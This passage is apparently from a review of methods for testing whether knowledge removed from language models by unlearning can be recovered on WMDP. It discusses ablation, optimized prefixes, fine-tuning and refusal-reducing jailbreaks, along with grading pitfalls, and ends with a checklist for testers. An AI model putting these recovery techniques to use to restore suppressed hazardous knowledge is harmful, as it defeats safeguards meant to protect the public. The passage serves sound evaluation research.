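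The results of gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B are mixed. The model's answers no longer had any overlap with the correct ones, while its fragmentation hardly changed, which Peleg and colleagues interpret as suppressed knowledge. Yet gradient ascent was the only method that consistently kept steering near chance on all three models. The study has no comparison model that never learned the subject, so it can't establish whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

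All three unlearned subjects are fiction or a famous author, and none is hazardous. Extending the measure to WMDP would take more than a new set of questions, because the anonymous versions depend on swapping names. A question about how a virus behaves may have no name to swap, and replacing its technical terms would often turn it into a different question.

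## Checking that a recovered score is recovered knowledge

Most recoveries so far are increases in WMDP accuracy, usually scored by taking the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model can score higher on this measure without regaining any hazardous knowledge, so a tester has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

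### Asking for the reasoning behind the letter

One way to check whether a correct multiple-choice answer reflects knowledge is to have the model explain it. The informal study of six Llama-3 models did this for two of them, RMU and RMU with ILU. Its author took questions that the models answered incorrectly before the recovery test and correctly after it, and sorted the models' explanations by whether they supported the correct option. For comparison, the author also graded explanations for questions that the models had answered correctly throughout.

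| Model and questions | Text supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Text is contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The figures of 40% and 47% don't clearly show that more than half of the recovery is spurious, because these models evidently give poor explanations whether or not an answer is new. Even when the test had not changed the letter, 30% to 37% of the explanations were contradictory or incoherent, against about 7% for the original Llama-3. In the plain RMU model, contradictions were equally common for new and older answers, so they can't be attributed to the test. But the test may have produced the 23% of newly correct letters that had no support in the text, since none of the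 older answers fell into that category.

A fairer baseline is therefore how often the same damaged model supports its other correct answers. The RMU model supported its newly correct answers about 63% as often as its other correct answers (40/63), and the version with ILU did so about 78% as often (47/60).

Luck accounts for some of the unsupported answers. The RMU model scored 53.9% after ablation. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then

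k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.539

which gives k ≈ 0.385. Only 0.385/0.539, or about 71%, of its correct answers would then rest on knowledge, and even a model that explained itself perfectly could not support the others.

The comparison group isn't ideal either. This model scored 28% before the ablation, barely above chance, so many of the answers counted as "correct throughout" were probably lucky guesses the first time. The samples are also small. Every percentage in the table fits groups of 30 answers. If so, the difference between 40% and 63% is 12 answers against 19, which is less than two standard errors. Grading explanations from the original model with the same direction removed would separate the effects of the ablation from those of the unlearning.

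A tester shouldn't simply cut the RMU model's 26-point gain to 40% of its size, because a damaged model may retain more knowledge than its explanations show, and the original model's score would need a similar reduction.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

A fluent answer does not by itself show that knowledge has been recovered. Łucki and colleagues found that an optimized prefix could easily turn the RMU model's gibberish back into normal conversation, but the model's answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident.

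They examined this with their 24 prefixes by having the RMU model write 50 tokens after each question. They then measured the text's perplexity under the original model, which is lower when that model predicts the text better. Fluent text has low perplexity. With the chat template, prefixes that gave more fluent text also gave higher WMDP scores, but only up to an accuracy of about 40%. The most accurate prefixes did not produce the most fluent text, and the prefixes with the most fluent text varied widely in accuracy. Judging these prefixes by fluency would have meant accepting some that recovered little and rejecting some that recovered a lot.

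In another of their experiments, small changes to the wording of the questions brought the RMU model's letter score to within 2.2 points of the original model's. They also used perplexity to measure how unlikely the RMU model was to write the original model's answers. Its perplexity was about 1,600 times the original model's on the ordinary questions and still about 16 times as high on the altered ones. Part of the remaining difference may come from the odd wording, but recovering nearly all of the letter score evidently didn't restore the model's ability to write the same answers.

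Feng and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning restored accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with different methods could have the same multiple-choice score but differ significantly on open questions.

### Errors in grading free text

Free-text grading needs its own checks because damaged models often write answers that a lenient grader will accept. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, describes a model unlearned with NPO whose answers listed several answer letters. A lenient grader gave it 0.90 when its proper score was 0.67. The grader did even worse when the prompt left out the answer options. On one benchmark, it then scored the correct letter only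 0.008 higher than a wrong one on average across 12 unlearned models, so its scores gave almost no information about what the models had forgotten.

A simple way to test a grader is to grade the same answers again with a wrong option marked as correct. If the score hardly changes, the grader is rewarding something other than the right answer. Counting shared words is a weak substitute for judging content. On questions about people's identities, the original model and one retrained without the data differed by only 0.05 when scored by word overlap, compared with 0.14 when a grader checked whether the answer named the right person.

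Refusals can also be mistaken for missing knowledge. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from the WMDP questions, reworded the questions that no longer made sense, and gave each one several times to two ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused some questions most of the time in this open form but almost never in the multiple-choice form. In multiple choice, it answered about the same share of these questions correctly as of the questions it never refused, so its refusals did not indicate whether it knew the answer.

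A grader who counts refusals as wrong answers will underestimate what a model knows. A jailbreak that only reduces refusals will then seem to recover knowledge that ordinary multiple choice could have detected. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers avoids both mistakes. Epifantsev and colleagues traced the drop in refusals to the instruction to answer with a letter, which made refusals less likely wherever it appeared in the prompt. A tester should therefore keep that instruction the same in the baseline and the test.

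### When the whole model improves

A rise in WMDP accuracy may also mean that a damaged model has regained general ability. In the study of six Llama-3 models, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the gradient-difference version from about chance to 54.1% on WMDP biology and 54.7% on MMLU, nearly equal gains of 28 and 30 points. The same training raised the RMU version's WMDP score by 41 points but lowered its MMLU score by three, so regained general ability can't explain that recovery.

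The author is probably right to treat the gradient-difference result as a general improvement, but that doesn't mean the model had lost its knowledge of biology. School mathematics contains no virology, so if the repaired model answered the questions from knowledge, that knowledge must have survived. The result can't show that unlearning targeted only the hazardous subject, because unlearning had disabled everything else too. Some of the 54% may also come from the model regaining its ability to read the options and rule out implausible ones.

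The same thing could happen in a test with fixed weights if the added text or the change to the activations repairs a general fault. To detect this, the tester measures MMLU scores for the original model, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model under the test. The tester then compares the share of the lost score that returns on each benchmark, which is more informative than the number of points. If WMDP and MMLU scores both regain about 60% of what they lost, the test has repaired the model in general. If the WMDP score regains 60% and the MMLU score had not dropped, the recovery is specific to the unlearned subject. Adding safe questions on neighbouring topics makes this check stricter, because a model can do well on most of MMLU while failing at biology.

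Checking a model's written answers is a quicker way to spot damage from unlearning. *RA²* (2026) measures the share of answers that are empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. In its tests on harmless questions, the models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference produced degenerate text throughout. For models like these, any recovery test will probably mix repair of the model's general ability to answer with recovery of the unlearned knowledge.

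### Sorting models by where they changed

TRIAGE, the framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, looks for such problems inside the model. It compares the original and unlearned weights on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and Wikitext. For each weight θᵢ, it computes

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

over a sample of the texts, where L is the model's next-token loss. This measures how sensitive the model's predictions on that text are to small changes in the weight. TRIAGE then takes the difference between the two models' lists of sensitivities and divides its length by the length of the original list, which gives a percentage shift for each kind of text.

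The shifts sort models into four classes:

- Unchanged: every shift is below 1.5%.
- Collapsed: the shift on Wikitext is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
- Localized: the shift is larger on the forget set than on neighbouring text.
- Collateral: the shift on neighbouring text is at least as large as on the forget set.

A model goes into the first class it fits. The table gives the results for 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how many points of WMDP accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the models regained after retraining.

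| Class | Methods | Shift on forget set (%) | Shift on neighbouring text (%) | Shift on Wikitext (%) | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Three less common methods | 0.03–0.08 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.2–0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Localized | RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| Collateral | A variant of RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6 | 6.6–17.8 | 0.2–2.2 | 5.9–30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, two others | 2.8–14.2 | 4.7–14.4 | 11.4–21.9 | 0.0–1.2 (one not retrained) |

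Both the unchanged models and the collapsed models regained almost nothing, the former because they had lost nothing and the latter because they no longer worked. Neither result is evidence of whether the unlearning removed knowledge.

The distinction between localized and collateral shifts is less certain. RMU's shift on the forget set is one percentage point larger than its shift on neighbouring text, but the neighbouring-text figure has a margin of error of 1.2 points. The classification also depends on the model. RMU was classed as unchanged on the larger Qwen3-32B and as collateral on Zephyr-7B.

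All four collateral methods looked selective when judged instead by the drops in accuracy on WMDP and the three neighbouring MMLU subjects. With DPO, for example, accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6%, although the internal shift there was 17.8%. Across the 12 methods, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.13). The internal change may be harmless, or the questions may have missed some damage.

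They also found that models with larger shifts on the forget set gained more from retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This may mostly reflect how much accuracy each model had lost. The collapsed models lost between 55% and 59% of their accuracy and ended at about chance, which implies an original score near 56%. RMU lost 48% of that, or about 27 points, and regained 27.4. Its variant lost about 30 points and regained 30.2. If this estimate is right, retraining restored nearly all the lost accuracy in both models, and the correlation is weak evidence of how deeply either method had worked.

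Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a shift may come from removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows. Testers can use TRIAGE mainly to identify models on which a recovery test would be uninformative. An MMLU score is almost as good for detecting collapse, so the internal measure mainly adds a warning about changes that don't show up in that score.

### Questions that the forget set doesn't cover

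WMDP questions may cover facts that are not in the forget set. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SHRED* after their method, which targets the specific content of the forget set, lowered WMDP cybersecurity scores by only about three to five points. They searched the forget set for every word of seven or more letters in each correct answer, excluding common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

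Many of these matches are accidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and compared them with the matching documents. In four cases, the document used the same word in an unrelated context. The fifth document would help with the answer, but it gave a similar example rather than the answer itself. From this they estimate that the forget set contains information that would help answer roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

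That estimate is very rough. One genuine match in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and the first five matches aren't a random sample. The 46.1% isn't a strict upper limit either, because the search ignored short technical terms and would miss a fact stated in different words. They didn't inspect any biology matches. The high biology figure may partly reflect the size of the biology forget set, whose more than 24,000 documents give many more chances for accidental matches than the 1,000 they used for cybersecurity.

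The mismatch affects what a recovery means, though it isn't necessarily a fault in WMDP, which is meant to cover a whole field. Hu and colleagues argue that RMU lowers the cybersecurity score much further because it disrupts the whole domain, including knowledge that the forget set never taught. If a test then restores an answer that was never in the forget set, it has undone that disruption but hasn't shown that the model kept the forget set's contents. A tester interested in those contents should identify the questions that the documents answer and score them separately.

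### Questions that need little knowledge

A model can answer some WMDP questions from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* leaves out 405 of the 1,273 biology questions (31.8%) because three language models all answered them correctly without seeing the question. If the three had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 1.6%, or some 20 questions. Some of the 405 may still test knowledge of biology, because a model that has it could recognize the only true statement among the options, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model understood the question.

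*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) identified some of the patterns. It found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Options such as "all of the above" are also correct most of the time, and gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, tends to choose them whatever the other options are. The paper tested this model on each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order, which a preference for one letter can't explain. With the question text removed, it still answered 39 of those 172 correctly in all 24 orders, and 72 in at least 20 orders.

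These shortcuts can look like a substantial recovery. If a test taught the RMU version of Zephyr-7B only to choose the longest option, its biology score would rise from 29.9% to 42%, or to 46% by the figure in *Deep Ignorance*. That would count as recovering 35% to 47% of the gap, even though the model had recovered no facts. The NPO version's scores of 45.1% after ablation and 46.0% with an optimized prefix are in or near this range, although nothing suggests that it was following such a rule. The RMU version's score of 64.7% after ablation is well above that range.

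Some evidence suggests that recovery favours guessable questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). The sample is too small to be sure of the pattern.

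A tester can check for shortcuts by reporting the score on the 868 biology questions that remain after removing the 405, or by running the recovery test with only the answer options. If accuracy rises as much without the question text as with it, the test has probably improved the model's guessing.

### What the score says about harm

A sound recovery on WMDP can be evidence of what a model's weights contain, but it doesn't measure the model's practical ability to help someone cause harm. *Deep Ignorance* describes the knowledge covered by the biology questions as related to biological threats "yet harmless". Choosing the right option is also much easier than planning a procedure, adapting it when something goes wrong and carrying it out with real materials. A model that has regained its full score may still confidently give a user wrong instructions. Assessing how dangerous a model is requires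 tests of complete tasks, ideally with people attempting them.

### A checklist for testers

1. Score the original and unlearned models on WMDP and MMLU, using the same prompt format and the same rule for non-answers as in the recovery test. This catches gains that come only from the format, and models that have lost nothing or have collapsed.
2. Estimate the sampling error, and choose the best prompt or setting on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. This catches lucky winners.
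3. Run the same test on the original model and, if possible, on a model that never learned the subject. This catches rewordings that make the questions easier and added context that teaches the answers.
4. When changing activations, repeat the test with control directions. This catches gains that any disturbance would have produced.
5. Score MMLU and safe neighbouring questions again with the test in place. This catches general repair as well as damage done by the test.
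6. Rescore without the shortcut questions, and try the options alone. This catches improved guessing.
7. Score the questions that the forget set covers separately. This catches the mistake of treating a disrupted field as lost content, or its repair as recovery of that content.
8. Grade written explanations for newly correct answers, for answers that were correct throughout and for the original model. Count refusals separately, and test the grader with a wrong answer key. This catches correct letters with no knowledge behind them, fluent wrong answers and graders that accept almost anything.
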